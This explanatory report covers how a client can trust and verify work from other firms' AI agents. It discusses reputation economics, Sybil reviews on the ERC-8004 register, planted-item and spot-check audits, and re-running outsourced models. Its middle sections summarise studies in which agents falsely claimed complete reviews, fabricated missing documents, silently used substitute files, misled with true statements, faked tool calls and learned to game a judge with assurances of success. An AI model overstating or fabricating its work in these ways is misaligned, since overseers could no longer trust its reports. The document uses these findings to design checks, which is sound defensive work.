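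*θv* + *R* > *fv*/(1 − *β*).

Gatta and colleagues use a fee of 6% and a stealable share of 70% as their standard case. Suppose clients entrust B with $10,000 a month. B can earn $600 a month honestly or take $7,000 once. If *β* is 0.95, the honest income is worth $12,000 today, and B stays honest unless a fresh start is worth more than $5,000. If *β* is 0.9, perhaps because B expects its clients to leave soon, the honest income is worth $6,000, which is less than the $7,000 B can take, so B cheats even if it can never work again.

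A better reputation can make cheating more tempting. With *β* at 0.9, every extra $1,000 of monthly work adds $700 to what B can steal and $600 to the value of staying honest. Suppose starting again would cost B a net $500. With $2,000 of work a month, cheating is worth $900 and honesty $1,200, so B stays honest. Once its good record has brought in $10,000 a month, cheating is worth $6,500 and honesty $6,000. The temptation grows with reputation when *θ* is larger than *f*/(1 − *β*) and shrinks when *θ* is smaller. Gatta and colleagues prove this for slowly changing reputations. In their computer solutions, the pattern breaks down as ratings respond faster to recent work, first in some states and then more widely.

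One unusually large job can give even a patient supplier a reason to cheat. Suppose B has a *β* of 0.95 and is honest in every ordinary month, but one client doubles the value B holds to $20,000 for a single month. B can now take $14,000. Honesty brings $1,200 this month and later fees worth $11,400, or $12,600 in all. In the published model the volume of work depends only on reputation, so this case goes slightly beyond it, but the comparison is the same. A can protect itself by releasing the contracts in batches, so that B never holds more than its future business is worth to it.

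Persistent identity matters because it lowers *R*. If B can re-register for a few cents and find new clients within a week, *R* is high and B will cheat even on smaller jobs. If every new name can be traced to the same company, that company still loses clients and faces lawsuits, so *R* falls. Gatta and colleagues compare an agent that must restart from almost nothing with one that keeps its name and part of its old record. The full restart generally deters more cheating because less of the reputation survives. A marketplace therefore gains little from permanent identities if it averages ratings so that one theft barely changes a score based on 500 good ones.

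The paper by Gatta and colleagues is theoretical, with numerical solutions, and they haven't fitted the model to market data. In the model, an agent that cheats always loses some or all of its reputation. That assumption fits a supplier that takes the money and disappears, but B's invented clauses may never be discovered, in which case B keeps both the $0.50 and its good rating. Reputation should therefore restrain false contribution claims less than the model suggests, to the extent that clients fail to notice them. A deposit would change B's incentives, and a later section covers how large it must be.

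### What a public register of reviews contained

One such market has public records. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for registers of AI agents on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together and anyone can read. It went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. It defines three registers, for identities, customer feedback and independent checks of the work.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected every identity and feedback event on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base from launch to 13 May 2026. The study also fetched the files the entries linked to and gathered data on transaction fees and payments to agents. It found no working register of independent checks on any of the three blockchains.

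| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with no link to a description file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Agents with a valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback that came from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
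| Rated agents with no feedback left once it is removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median fee for submitting one review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most of the 173,473 registered agents were placeholders. Most agents on BSC had a valid file, a higher share than on the other chains, but very few of those files declared any service. One stock description of a trading agent covered 49,187 agents, almost all of them on BSC. The shares in the third row count services that owners declared, so the share of agents that actually worked may be lower. Some placeholders exist for an innocent reason, which is that platforms register identities in bulk and hand them out. One account linked to a platform called Nookplot received 6,975 identities and passed 6,909 of them to separate addresses.

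To find coordinated reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's account back to the account that first sent it money, and grouped reviewers whose trail led to the same source. Across the three blockchains, reviewers flagged this way wrote about 92% of all feedback. The method can group unrelated people, for instance if a company paid the first fees for all its customers, so its percentages are estimates of coordination and don't prove common ownership. But the behaviour of the biggest groups also suggests coordination. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of those accounts then never made another transaction.

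On Base, the reviewers seem to have rated agents whether or not there was anything to review. Of the 28,592 rated agents there, 11,800 had no link to a description file. On Ethereum, the flagged reviewers were more selective. Their feedback reached 81% of the rated agents that declared a service, which are the agents a customer would be most likely to hire, compared with 26% of all rated agents.

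Even honest feedback would have been hard to use. ERC-8004 sets no scale, so reviewers put marks out of 5, marks out of 100, yes-or-no answers and dollar revenues in the same field. The register summarises scores with a plain average, which a single reviewer can move to any value. For an agent with *n* reviews averaging *m*, a score of (*n* + 1)*τ* − *nm* brings the average to *τ*. The most reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and one score of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero. Capping scores at 100 would prevent that attack but do little against inflated scores, since the typical agent needed just one more top score to reach an average of 90.

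Reviewers didn't have to be customers either. At least 98.7% of the feedback on each blockchain came with no proof of payment and no link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent a payment of the type used by x402, a payment protocol for agents. Adding a proof of payment made no visible difference, because nobody verified it. Flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the Base feedback that declared a payment and the same share of the feedback that offered no evidence. The only rule the registry enforces against self-praise is that owners can't review their own agents, and an owner can get round this by opening another account.

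Xiong and colleagues found that a fake review on Base cost about a quarter of a cent, while the median paid agent received $0.70 in payments they could trace, 259 times as much. But $0.70 is very little money, and most agents in the register had no traceable payments. The figures show that manipulation was cheap and common, but not that it cost anybody much. Xiong and colleagues say they did not test whether it led to losses.

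They conclude that ERC-8004 provides the public identities and public feedback it promises, but that these "do not necessarily establish *trust*". They attribute this to its design, which leaves rating scales, evidence and reviewer filtering to outside services, most of which don't exist yet. Among other changes, they recommend tying each review to a verified payment or task, replacing the average with a median, and limiting each owner's influence instead of each account's.

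### Misleading records without fake accounts

An agent's reviews can all be genuine and still be a poor guide to its next job. B might process 300 two-page contracts perfectly and then bid for 1,200 long ones with amendments. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, note that trust is specific to a task, so A may have reason to trust B with one kind of work but not with another. An overall score hides this difference. A should look for reviews of similar work at a similar price, even if there are only a few.

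Weighting reviews by the amount paid, as Xiong and colleagues suggest, makes a record built on trivial jobs count for less. But this weighting also gives B a reason to hire itself. B can pay $5,000 from one of its accounts to another and write itself a glowing review, losing only the transaction fees.

False bad reviews are harder to stop, because the reviewer can be a real customer. A competitor could hire B's agent for a $5 job, receive good work and still leave a bad review. Proof of payment would make the review look more credible. ERC-8004 lets B attach a reply, but the reply doesn't change B's average rating.

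There is little evidence of how common this is. For agents that also had unflagged reviews, the flagged reviews lowered the score by a median of 9.1 points on BSC and raised it by 11 on Ethereum. The drop on BSC could suggest sabotage, but automatic filler is more likely. In the large BSC group that Xiong and colleagues describe, 20 reviewers wrote 21,863 reviews of 312 agents, and 73% of those reviews gave the same score, 70.

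An agent can also keep a good record after its owner or model changes. An ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can transfer, and the feedback stays with the identity, so a company with no history can buy an identity with good feedback. B can also keep its identity, replace the model behind its agent with a cheaper one, and retain the rating that the old model earned.

### Six bases of trust, and the case for reputation

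Hu and Rong examined the designs of A2A, ERC-8004 and other protocols and compared six bases on which one agent can trust another, including reputation.

| Basis | What A relies on | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | A credential that somebody has signed, such as a certificate of B's identity or role | Quick to check, and B can carry it from client to client | Depends on the issuer, and may be out of date |
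| Claim | B's own description of its agent | Costs almost nothing, and A needs it to find B at all | Nobody has verified it |
| Proof | Cryptographic or hardware evidence of what B's agent did | A need not know or trust B | Expensive, and needs a task that A can specify exactly |
| Stake | Money that B loses if it misbehaves | Gives B a reason to be honest | Works only if somebody detects the misbehaviour |
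| Reputation | Other customers' feedback on B | Adapts over time and carries a lot of information | Slow to build, and open to collusion, Sybil identities and false reports |
| Constraint | Technical limits on what B's agent can reach | Contains the damage whatever B intends | Can make the agent less useful, and agents sometimes escape |

Hu and Rong conclude that no single basis for trusting an agent is enough. They would require proof and stake for actions with serious consequences, use credentials to identify and find agents, and add reputation on top. They based this on a comparison of designs and did not run an experiment.

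They are particularly wary of reputation for agents built on language models. Such an agent can have an excellent history and still follow a malicious instruction hidden in the next document it reads, so one of A's suppliers could subvert B's agent with a line of text in a contract. Human contractors with good records sometimes perform badly too, but a stranger can't usually change their instructions in the middle of a job.

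Reputation is still useful. It can cover work that has no test, such as a forecast of which suppliers will fail, where the experience of past clients may be the best evidence A can get. It can reflect a decline in quality that a certificate issued last year would miss. It also helps the other bases to work, since somebody has to notice misbehaviour before B can lose its stake, and it is often a customer who notices and complains. Despite their warnings, Gatta and colleagues find that reputation is a real asset to an honest agent, and in their model it restrains an agent whose future fees are worth more than it could steal.

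Supporters of ERC-8004 can also object that the 2026 measurement judged it by unfiltered averages, which are open to Sybil attacks according to its own specification. The standard's summary function requires the caller to choose whose reviews to count. If A counts only reviews from companies it knows, a thousand invented customers have no effect. This is a strong reply, and most of what Xiong and colleagues found does not count against it. But if B has never worked for anyone A knows, A has no reviews to count, and an open register is meant for that situation.

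A could then give B a small trial, which Hu and Rong list among the ways to follow up an unverified claim. A trial of fifty contracts would show A how many clauses B's agent misses, but it would show less about B's honesty, because B has little to gain by cheating on a $25 job when a $600 one may follow.

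## Checking that reported work was done

B's agent delivers its records and reports in a summary that it read all 1,200 contracts. A can accept the summary or check it, and how much A should check depends on how often such summaries are wrong.

### How often agents overstate their work

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured this on jobs much like B's. They gave agents built on twelve models five review tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service or turning a software team's backlog into a work plan. Each task came with 100 to 519 files, and the model could take in all their text at once. The instructions put no pressure on the agents and asked them to explain how they had scoped the review.

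To measure coverage, the researchers listed the lines of text that occurred in only one file of a task. They counted a file as touched if at least one of its unique lines appeared in the output of the agent's tools, so listing a file's name was not enough. Even by this lenient measure, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In their final reports, agents falsely claimed a complete review in 52.8% of those incomplete runs, didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%, and admitted it in only about one in five.

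Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents missed 58.2% of them in runs where they falsely claimed a full review, compared with 32.4% in runs where they touched every file. They missed even more, 76.8%, in runs where they admitted that their review was incomplete, but the reader had been warned.

A second experiment of 1,200 runs tested whether delegation helps. It used six models, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, on the same five tasks. The agent had to do everything itself in half the runs, and had to give substantial parts of the work to subagents (helper agents that it starts and directs) in the other half.

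| | Working alone | With subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Unique lines read, on average | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Share of all reviews with a misleading report | 46.0% | 30.5% |

The last row follows from the two above it. Delegation made the work more complete, so fewer reports misled overall, but an agent that did leave a gap was less likely to disclose it. The drop in disclosure was clear only in Anthropic's models, because OpenAI's almost never disclosed a gap under either rule. The main agent may have just repeated what its subagents told it. In documentation that Smyth and colleagues quote, Anthropic acknowledges that one of the models, Claude Opus 5, can pass on subagents' claims without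 verifying them. B's agent could do the same with E's report. But the subagents in the experiment had the same owner as the main agent, so it can't show what happens when they belong to another company.

The researchers designed the tasks to require thoroughness because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. The rates therefore apply to long, tedious reviews, such as reading 1,200 contracts.

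Agents also overstate what they did in shorter, everyday tasks. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents, and compared each report with the record of what the agent had done. 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or didn't support, and 57 contained three or more. The developers had all agreed to log their sessions on public projects, so the rate inside companies could differ.

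Yang and colleagues also collected 339 claims that the agent admitted were wrong or unsupported after a developer challenged them. They sorted these into four categories with eleven subtypes, and some claims fell into more than one category. The last column of the table below applies each category to the invented job.

| Category | Claims | Example from the sessions | What A should ask about B's report |
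|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | An agent reported "Done" after 225 tests passed, but had sent the change to the wrong place | Do the records cover all six kinds of clause, annexes included? |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | An agent reported 14 pending items when there were ten | Does the number of records match the number of files? |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | An agent stated an untested guess about a silent audio player as fact | What shows that this file was unreadable? |
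| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | An agent reported that a new version was running well when the health check had tested the old one | Does this quotation come from the current version of the contract? |

In many of these cases, the agent did real work and then overstated what it had achieved. These claims are hard to spot because the passing tests and finished edits are genuine.

Yang and colleagues then built a detector on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that checks the report against the full record of the session for the four kinds of problem. It caught 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of its alarms were correct. When the same model was simply asked to look for unfaithful claims, it caught 59.7%, and 78.8% of its alarms were correct. Both results were scored against human annotations, which the researchers warn may share some of the detector's errors. A more basic problem for A is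 that the detector needs the record of what B's agent did, and that record is on B's server.

### Invented files and misleading true statements

An agent that can't do part of a job may claim to have done it and invent the evidence. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks in which something was broken or missing. One group of tasks asked the agent to download and analyse a document that did not exist. On average, the models wrote the document themselves in 45% of these tasks, saved it under the requested name and passed it off as the download. The rate reached 70% for one DeepSeek model. It was zero for GPT-5, because GPT-5 labelled the files it made up as synthetic. The average was 22% when the document existed but the agent had no tool to download it. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current rates may differ.

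In another group of tasks, the agent could not open the requested file, but a readable file with a similar name was in the same folder. On average, agents answered from the substitute without saying so in 54% of these tasks. B's agent could do this with a draft of contract 417 if the signed version was a scan it couldn't read.

Guo and colleagues also tested what makes hidden failures more common, using three of the models that deceived most. These models hid the failure in 87.5% to 95% of tasks when the answer format was fixed, such as multiple choice, and in 47.5% to 72.5% when it wasn't. This supports giving B an "unreadable" option in the record format. Telling the agents to report problems and not to guess reduced hidden failures from 64–83% to 25–50%. A should include this instruction but still needs to check the work.

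A report can also mislead without containing a false sentence. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulates a company in which four employees let their agents divide up the team's tasks. Two of the agents learn from private messages that their employee refuses to work with a colleague who has harassed her. They are told to keep private matters private, but the agent chairing the discussion keeps asking for reasons. Of 135 agents that tried to avoid the pairing, 41 made false claims. Another 66 misled the other agents using only true statements, usually by giving a genuine consideration as if it were their actual reason. In a variant with five of the seven models, adding an instruction never to lie made no clear difference, and about 30 of 100 agents made false claims with or without it.

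This was a single scenario with a sympathetic motive, so the rates are weak evidence about contractors. But the 66 agents show a weakness in checking a report sentence by sentence. B might write, "Our agent ran on all 1,200 files, and every quotation matches its page." Both parts could be true even if the agent gave up on 300 files and entered "none found" for each. A is better off checking a claim that A defined in advance than the sentences B chose to write.

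### What carries over to agents of rival companies

Most of this evidence comes from agents reporting to their own user, who had no reason to want a false report and could usually look at the record. The *Trilemma* agents represented different people, but those people all worked for the same company. No one has measured how often an agent working for B gives a false report to a paying client like A.

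The percentages could be higher or lower for B. Its engineers can add checks, and it risks losing a client, which could lower them. But B earns $0.50 for every record and has to pay for any corrections, which could raise them. The finding that false reports don't require a motive does seem to apply to B. The agents in these studies produced them without any instruction to deceive and with no money at stake, so an honest supplier can send one too.

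A also has much less to check the report against. It can ask B for the record of the session, but B or the agent could edit it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and found clear evidence of fake tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, from agents that expected a scorer to read them (cited in Smyth and colleagues). A should therefore rely mainly on the delivered work and on records that it keeps itself.

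### Inspecting the work and the access log

A should check the delivered records first and B's summary last. The acceptance program from the agreement covers the whole job and takes almost no compute to run. Requiring exact quotations can catch misreported clauses as well as made-up ones. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single flawed mathematical proof to approve. In the runs where the model approved it, the model described the faulty step in its correct form, as if it had seen the standard version of the argument. Similarly, an agent reading contracts could see an unusual liability clause and report the usual one. A paraphrase would hide this error, which an exact quotation would expose.

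Next, A can compare the coverage B claims with the log of A's document store. The log shows whether an agent opened a contract, but not how much of it the agent read. In the experiments by Smyth and colleagues, 17.8% of the runs that touched every file read less than half of the unique lines. A can get a better estimate by serving contracts one page at a time, so that the log shows if B's agent stopped at page 3 of 60, although an agent could still fetch every page and ignore most of them.

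When the delivered work is software, A should copy the code to a fresh machine, install only what the agreement lists, and run A's own copy of the tests. The worker's machine may hold leftover files or settings that the code needs to run, and the worker may have changed the tests. The test environment also has to resemble the place where the code will be used. In one session that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent tested a plug-in with a stand-in for the main program and said that it should start normally, but it froze as soon as the user tried it with the real program. Rerunning the same test on a clean machine would not have revealed the problem, because the test would still have used the stand-in.

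Finding the clauses that B's agent missed still depends on D's rereading.

### Random spot checks

Suppose B skipped a share *f* of the contracts and invented the records, and D rereads *k* contracts chosen at random. Each choice avoids the skipped contracts with probability 1 − *f*, so all *k* choices avoid them with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*. The chance that D's sample includes at least one skipped contract is therefore

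1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

If B skipped 10% of the contracts, D has a 95.8% chance of finding at least one skipped contract in 30 checks. If B skipped only 2% (24 contracts), that chance falls to 45.5%, and D needs about 149 checks to raise it to 95%.

| Contracts D rereads | B skipped 25% | B skipped 10% | B skipped 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94.4% | 65.1% | 18.3% |
| 30 | Over 99.9% | 95.8% | 45.5% |
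| 60 | Over 99.9% | 99.8% | 70.2% |
| 149 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 95.1% |

As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of catching skipped work takes about 3/*f* checks, where *f* is the fraction skipped. The size of the job hardly matters, so if 10% of the contracts were skipped, 30 checks are about as likely to reveal it in a job of 120,000 as in one of 1,200. This makes spot checks cheap on large jobs. If D charges $0.40 per contract, the 60 checks in the agreement cost $24, and 149 would cost about $60, or a tenth of B's fee.

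The formula assumes that D might draw the same contract twice. D won't reread a contract it has already checked, so its real chance of finding a skipped one is slightly higher, and about 140 checks give it a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 24. But spot checks are almost useless for finding a single invented record, because D would have to read 1,140 of the 1,200 records to have a 95% chance of finding it.

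The formula also assumes that D recognises a skipped contract when it rereads one. D may overlook the problem, or the contract may have none of the six kinds of clause, so that the "none found" entered by B's agent is correct. If D recognises only half of the skipped contracts it rereads, *f* has to be halved. With 10% skipped, D then has a 78.5% chance of catching B with 30 checks, and needs 59 checks for a 95% chance.

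Honest mistakes make it harder to decide what to do about a bad record. Suppose a careful supplier gets 1% of its records wrong. If A rejects a job whenever D finds even one bad record among the 30 it checks, A will reject 26% of this supplier's jobs. If A rejects only when D finds two or more, that falls to 3.6%, but the chance of catching a supplier with 10% bad records also falls, from 95.8% to 81.6%. A can recover the difference by having more contracts checked.

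B's agent is also unlikely to skip at random, because skipping the longest contracts saves the most work. Suppose B skipped the 24 longest contracts, which hold 10% of all the pages. If D picks 30 contracts to check with equal probability, D catches B 45.5% of the time. If D picks them with probability proportional to length, each pick has a 10% chance of landing on a skipped contract, and the figure goes back up to 95.8%.

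The selection has to happen after delivery, since B would otherwise read the chosen contracts carefully and skip the rest. B also has reason to distrust the selection, because A could pick contracts it already knows to be wrong and claim they were chosen at random. To prevent this, each company can choose a secret number and send the other a hash of it before either number is revealed. The two numbers together then determine the sample, so neither company can control which contracts are chosen.

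### Planted items

Spot checks are expensive because somebody has to work out the right answer each time. With planted items, A does this work in advance. It mixes in contracts whose clauses it already knows, without marking them, and a program compares B's records with the known answers. (A could also give some contracts to a second worker and compare the results, a method that the next section covers.)

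If A plants 30 contracts and B's agent skips 10% of all contracts at random, there is again a 95.8% chance that it skips at least one of the planted ones. At the agreed price, the planted contracts add $15 to B's bill, and A also pays for preparing them.

A faulty planted clause can make an honest worker look dishonest, so A should test each one first. Smyth and colleagues tested the defects in their experiments this way. They confirmed that a model reviewing only the relevant files reported the defect, that the model reported nothing once they had removed it, and that a defect spread over several files could not be found from only some of them. A could run the first two tests on every planted clause.

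To detect skipping, A needs to plant items that nobody who read the page would miss, such as a termination clause under its own heading. Agents can miss harder items even when they read the page. In the same experiments, agents reported 83.2% of defects when their tools had displayed all the necessary lines, and 1.8% when they hadn't. At those rates, an agent that reads all 30 planted contracts still misses about 5 items, while one that skips 10% of the contracts misses about 7.5, and chance could easily produce that difference. Hard items are still useful for measuring how skilled B's agent is.

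Planted items stop working if the agent can recognise them. An invented supplier with no trace on the internet would stand out, as would a file created a year after all the others. Real contracts that A's lawyers have already read make better plants than invented ones. A should avoid using the same plants twice, because B can keep a list of them. Similarly, Smyth and colleagues don't publish their test files because future models could learn the planted defects in training. Models do sometimes suspect a test, as Taraz and colleagues often saw in their simulated company, although their suspicion did not stop the agents from deceiving.

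Planted items also let A cheat by changing the "known" answers after B has delivered. To rule this out, A can send B a hash of the list of planted items and their answers at the start of the job and reveal the list at the end.

### Language models as checkers

D's agent can reread far more contracts than a human lawyer for the same money, if its judgement is good enough. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that studied coding reports, tested something similar in *Among Us*. They combined five language models, each specialised in one field, with a sixth that they had made malicious through instructions, further training or changes to its internal workings. The models answered questions from ten standard tests, working together in eight ways. In some, a router chose one model to answer each question. In others, the models debated, or a program combined their outputs.

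The malicious model lowered performance by an average of 7.12% in reasoning and 7.94% in safety, which here includes declining requests that a model should not fulfil. The losses varied widely. With one of the routing methods, the worst type of malicious model lowered the average score by 35%, because the router picks one model to answer alone. When the models' predictions were blended word by word, the malicious model caused no visible loss on average, because each model had only a small influence. A's job is closer to routing, because each contract goes to a single worker.

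Yang and colleagues then added a supervisor, which scores every model's first answer and disables the lowest-scoring models. They tried Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general language model acting as a judge, and a reward model (a model trained to score answers) built on a different base. The two supervisors performed about equally well. On average, the defences restored performance to 95.31% of its level before the malicious model joined. This average includes a version without a supervisor, in which the models themselves identified suspicious members. That version recovered about 4.5% less than the supervisors did.

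The 95.31% figure is the share of the original performance that was restored, not the share of the damage repaired. For example, the malicious model reduced one router's score on a safety test from 0.568 to 0.368, and the reward model brought it back to 0.541, which is 95.24% of the original. The defences worked less well for safety than for other subjects. Recovery on that test averaged about 89% and was about 75% in the worst case.

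Some of the recovery probably had nothing to do with catching the malicious model. In one of the methods based on exchanging text, the team scored 0.643 on a programming test before the malicious model joined, and 0.879 with both the malicious model and a supervisor. The supervisor seems to have improved the results by removing weak answers, whoever gave them. That is useful if A only wants better output, but it is a poor basis for withholding payment, because a rule that disables the lowest scorer will disable someone even when every worker is honest.

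The attackers were also simpler than a dishonest supplier would be. They gave bad answers, whereas B's agent would try to give records that look right. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt to their checker. The supervisors judged whether answers were good, which a model can often tell from the question and the answer alone. But D's agent, however capable, can't tell from B's record whether anybody opened contract 417 and needs the contract and the access log to check.

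D's agent should also work without B's summary, at least at first. The coding study by Yang and colleagues cites evidence that language-model judges can reward confident closing language. It also describes Qwen-AgentWorld, a program that simulates the results of an agent's actions. During training, the program learned to add assurances of success to its output, which raised its scores from a judge without making the simulation more accurate.

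### A checker built on the same model as the worker

Suppose B's agent and D's agent run on the same model, which tends to overlook liability caps in annexes. B's agent misses the cap in contract 417, D's agent rereads the contract and misses it too, and A receives a signed confirmation that the record is correct. Extra checkers are less useful when they share weaknesses. Two checkers that each miss half of the bad records will together miss a quarter if their misses are independent, but still half if they miss the same ones.

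To test this, Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by Opus 4.6 together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Reviews by different models also overlapped less. Both reviews found between 37% and 46% of the errors that at least one of them found, compared with 52% when the same model did both.

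However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. A cheaper model from a different company, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than the model that wrote the material. A client should therefore choose a checker that is both different from the worker and at least as capable. Song works alone, and the study has not been peer reviewed. Song also excluded one set of same-model reviews because nobody could confirm that it was unedited model output, and describes the remaining same-model records as unverified.

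A checker that uses a different model from the worker may still make the same mistakes. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 language models in which, on one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more errors in common. A client that pays for the best available worker and the best available checker, each from a different company, may therefore get a less independent check than it expects.

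In *Among Us*, the judge that shared its base model with the workers did about as well as the one that didn't. This is weaker evidence than it seems that shared blind spots aren't a problem. Shared blind spots matter when the worker is trying to get the answer right, but here the malicious model gave wrong answers because the researchers had made it do so, and an unmodified copy of the same model could often tell that the answers were wrong.

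A checker might also favour work that resembles its own. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reviews the research and describes the effect as real but small and varied. In one study it covers, judges gave models from their own family between 3.4 and 8.4 points more. In another, 20 judges compared answers of equal quality, and eight favoured their own answers while nine marked them down. Several studies suggest that style explains much of the effect, since it faded when the judges had to check facts. This matters less for D, who compares quotations with contracts, than it would for a checker grading essays.

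A can't easily find out which model B or D uses, but it can measure how well D checks. Before giving D the 60 records to reread, A changes ten of them, for example by deleting a liability cap or replacing a clause with one from another contract. If D approves all ten, it probably read nothing. If it catches five, A can count each of D's checks as half a check in the sampling formula. The changes should resemble mistakes that agents made on A's earlier jobs, since errors invented by a person may be easier to spot than those the models tend to share. The test fails if B and D are in contact, because B knows what it delivered and can tell D which records A changed. The section on payments and deposits covers bribed checkers.

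## Checking that outsourced computation was run as claimed

C has agreed to score A's contracts with a named model and charges that model's price. D can reread a contract and judge whether C's score is reasonable. But a smaller model will often give the same score, so a reasonable score is weak evidence that C ran the named model.

C can save money by serving a compressed version of the model, substituting a cheaper model, or switching between models from request to request (*One Token Is Enough*, 2026). The compression method is *quantization*, which stores the model's numbers with fewer digits to save memory but may reduce quality. C could also return a prepared answer whatever the input (*NanoZK*, 2026). Such cheating already happens in some form. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, cite research that documented false claims about models among sellers of paid model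 access.

The agreement should state how much compression A will accept. *IMMACULATE* (2026), an auditing method, treats running a model in a 16-bit number format as honest and running it in an 8-bit format as cheating. If the agreement names only the model, C could reasonably argue that both formats are allowed.

### Duplicate assignment, voting and spot checks

Volunteer computing projects, which send calculations to volunteers' home computers, had this problem long before language models. SETI@home, which searched radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life, paid its volunteers nothing, but its managers still caught some of them claiming credit for unfinished tasks to climb the ranking of top contributors.

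The traditional defence was to give each task to several volunteers and accept the majority's answer. Luis Sarmenta's *Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms for Volunteer Computing Systems* (2002) shows that errors fall exponentially with the number of copies. But voting at least doubles the work, and it works poorly when there are many saboteurs. Suppose each result has a 10% chance of being wrong and all wrong results agree. The majority answer is then wrong 2.8% of the time with three copies and 0.9% with five. If 40% of results are wrong, the figures are 35% and 32%, so the extra copies help very little.

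Sarmenta's alternative, spot-checking, adds only a fraction to the work. The manager occasionally gives each volunteer a task whose correct result it already knows. Spot-checking is more effective on long projects, because a saboteur who does more tasks faces more checks, and the manager can discard all the results from a volunteer it catches.

He then combined the two methods by giving each volunteer a credibility score, an estimate of how likely its results are to be right. Suppose 10% of volunteers are saboteurs who falsify half their results. A volunteer who has passed five spot checks has a 0.35% chance of being a saboteur, and its next result has a 0.17% chance of being false. The manager might accept that result without repeating the task, but give a newcomer's task to a second volunteer as well. Sarmenta studied all three methods in simulations run on his own volunteer network.

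A could use this approach by paying another company, F, to score the same contracts with the same model. That doubles the bill, and it fails if C and F collude, which a later section covers. It also assumes that C and F will get the same answer if both run the model honestly, which isn't always true with language models.

### Running the model again

A can instead have D repeat a sample of C's work. For each contract, C keeps the exact prompt, the output, the number format, the software version and the random seed (the starting value for any random choices the model makes). After delivery, A picks contracts at random, and D runs the named model on them with the same settings. If C used a cheaper model throughout, one reliable re-run exposes this. If C used one for only some contracts, the sampling formula for spot checks gives the number of re-runs A needs.

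D needs a copy of the model to do this, so the method works for models that anyone can download. If C rents a closed model from its developer, only the developer can repeat the run.

Even then, D may get a different answer from an honest C. Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, because each sum rounds back down, but adding the two 4s together first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The graphics processors (GPUs) that run language models split large sums into parts, and the order of addition varies. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) traces the differences to causes including the type of GPU, the software version and the way several GPUs share one model. Most of these differences are harmless. But when two candidates for the next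 token are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the text may then differ too.

One solution is to make every run produce identical results. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) cites software from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that gives the same results however many other requests the GPU is handling. The SGLang serving system has adopted it. Lin and Zhang sent 16 requests to a small live network, using settings that remove random choices, and each of its two models gave identical text every time. But all the machines reported the same type of GPU, so the test doesn't show what happens when C and D use different ones.

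A checker can also allow for small differences. In *DiFR* (2025), the provider and the checker share a random seed, and the checker compares each token in the output with the one its own copy of the model would have picked. An honest run should match almost everywhere. The method distinguished runs of a model compressed to 4 bits from honest runs almost perfectly within 300 tokens, with no extra work for the provider. Checking is also faster than generating the text, because a model generates one token at a time, while a checker that already has the text can process all the tokens together.

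A needs a very low rate of false alarms if it is going to penalise C. Suppose A withholds an amount *H* of C's pay, audits each job with probability *p*, and keeps *H* if C fails. An audit catches a cheat with probability *d* and wrongly fails an honest job with probability *f*. To deter cheating, *pdH* must be at least *g*, the amount C saves by cheating on a job. But an honest C loses *pfH* per job on average, and will leave if that exceeds a share *ε* of its fee *r*. Both conditions can hold only if

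*f*/*d* ≤ *εr*/*g*.

Lin and Zhang derive this limit and show that it doesn't depend on the audit rate or the amount withheld. If cheating saves the entire fee, audits catch 90% of cheats, and honest suppliers will accept a 1% loss, the false alarm rate can't exceed 0.9%. An audit that wrongly fails 1% of honest jobs is therefore not accurate enough, however rarely A uses it.

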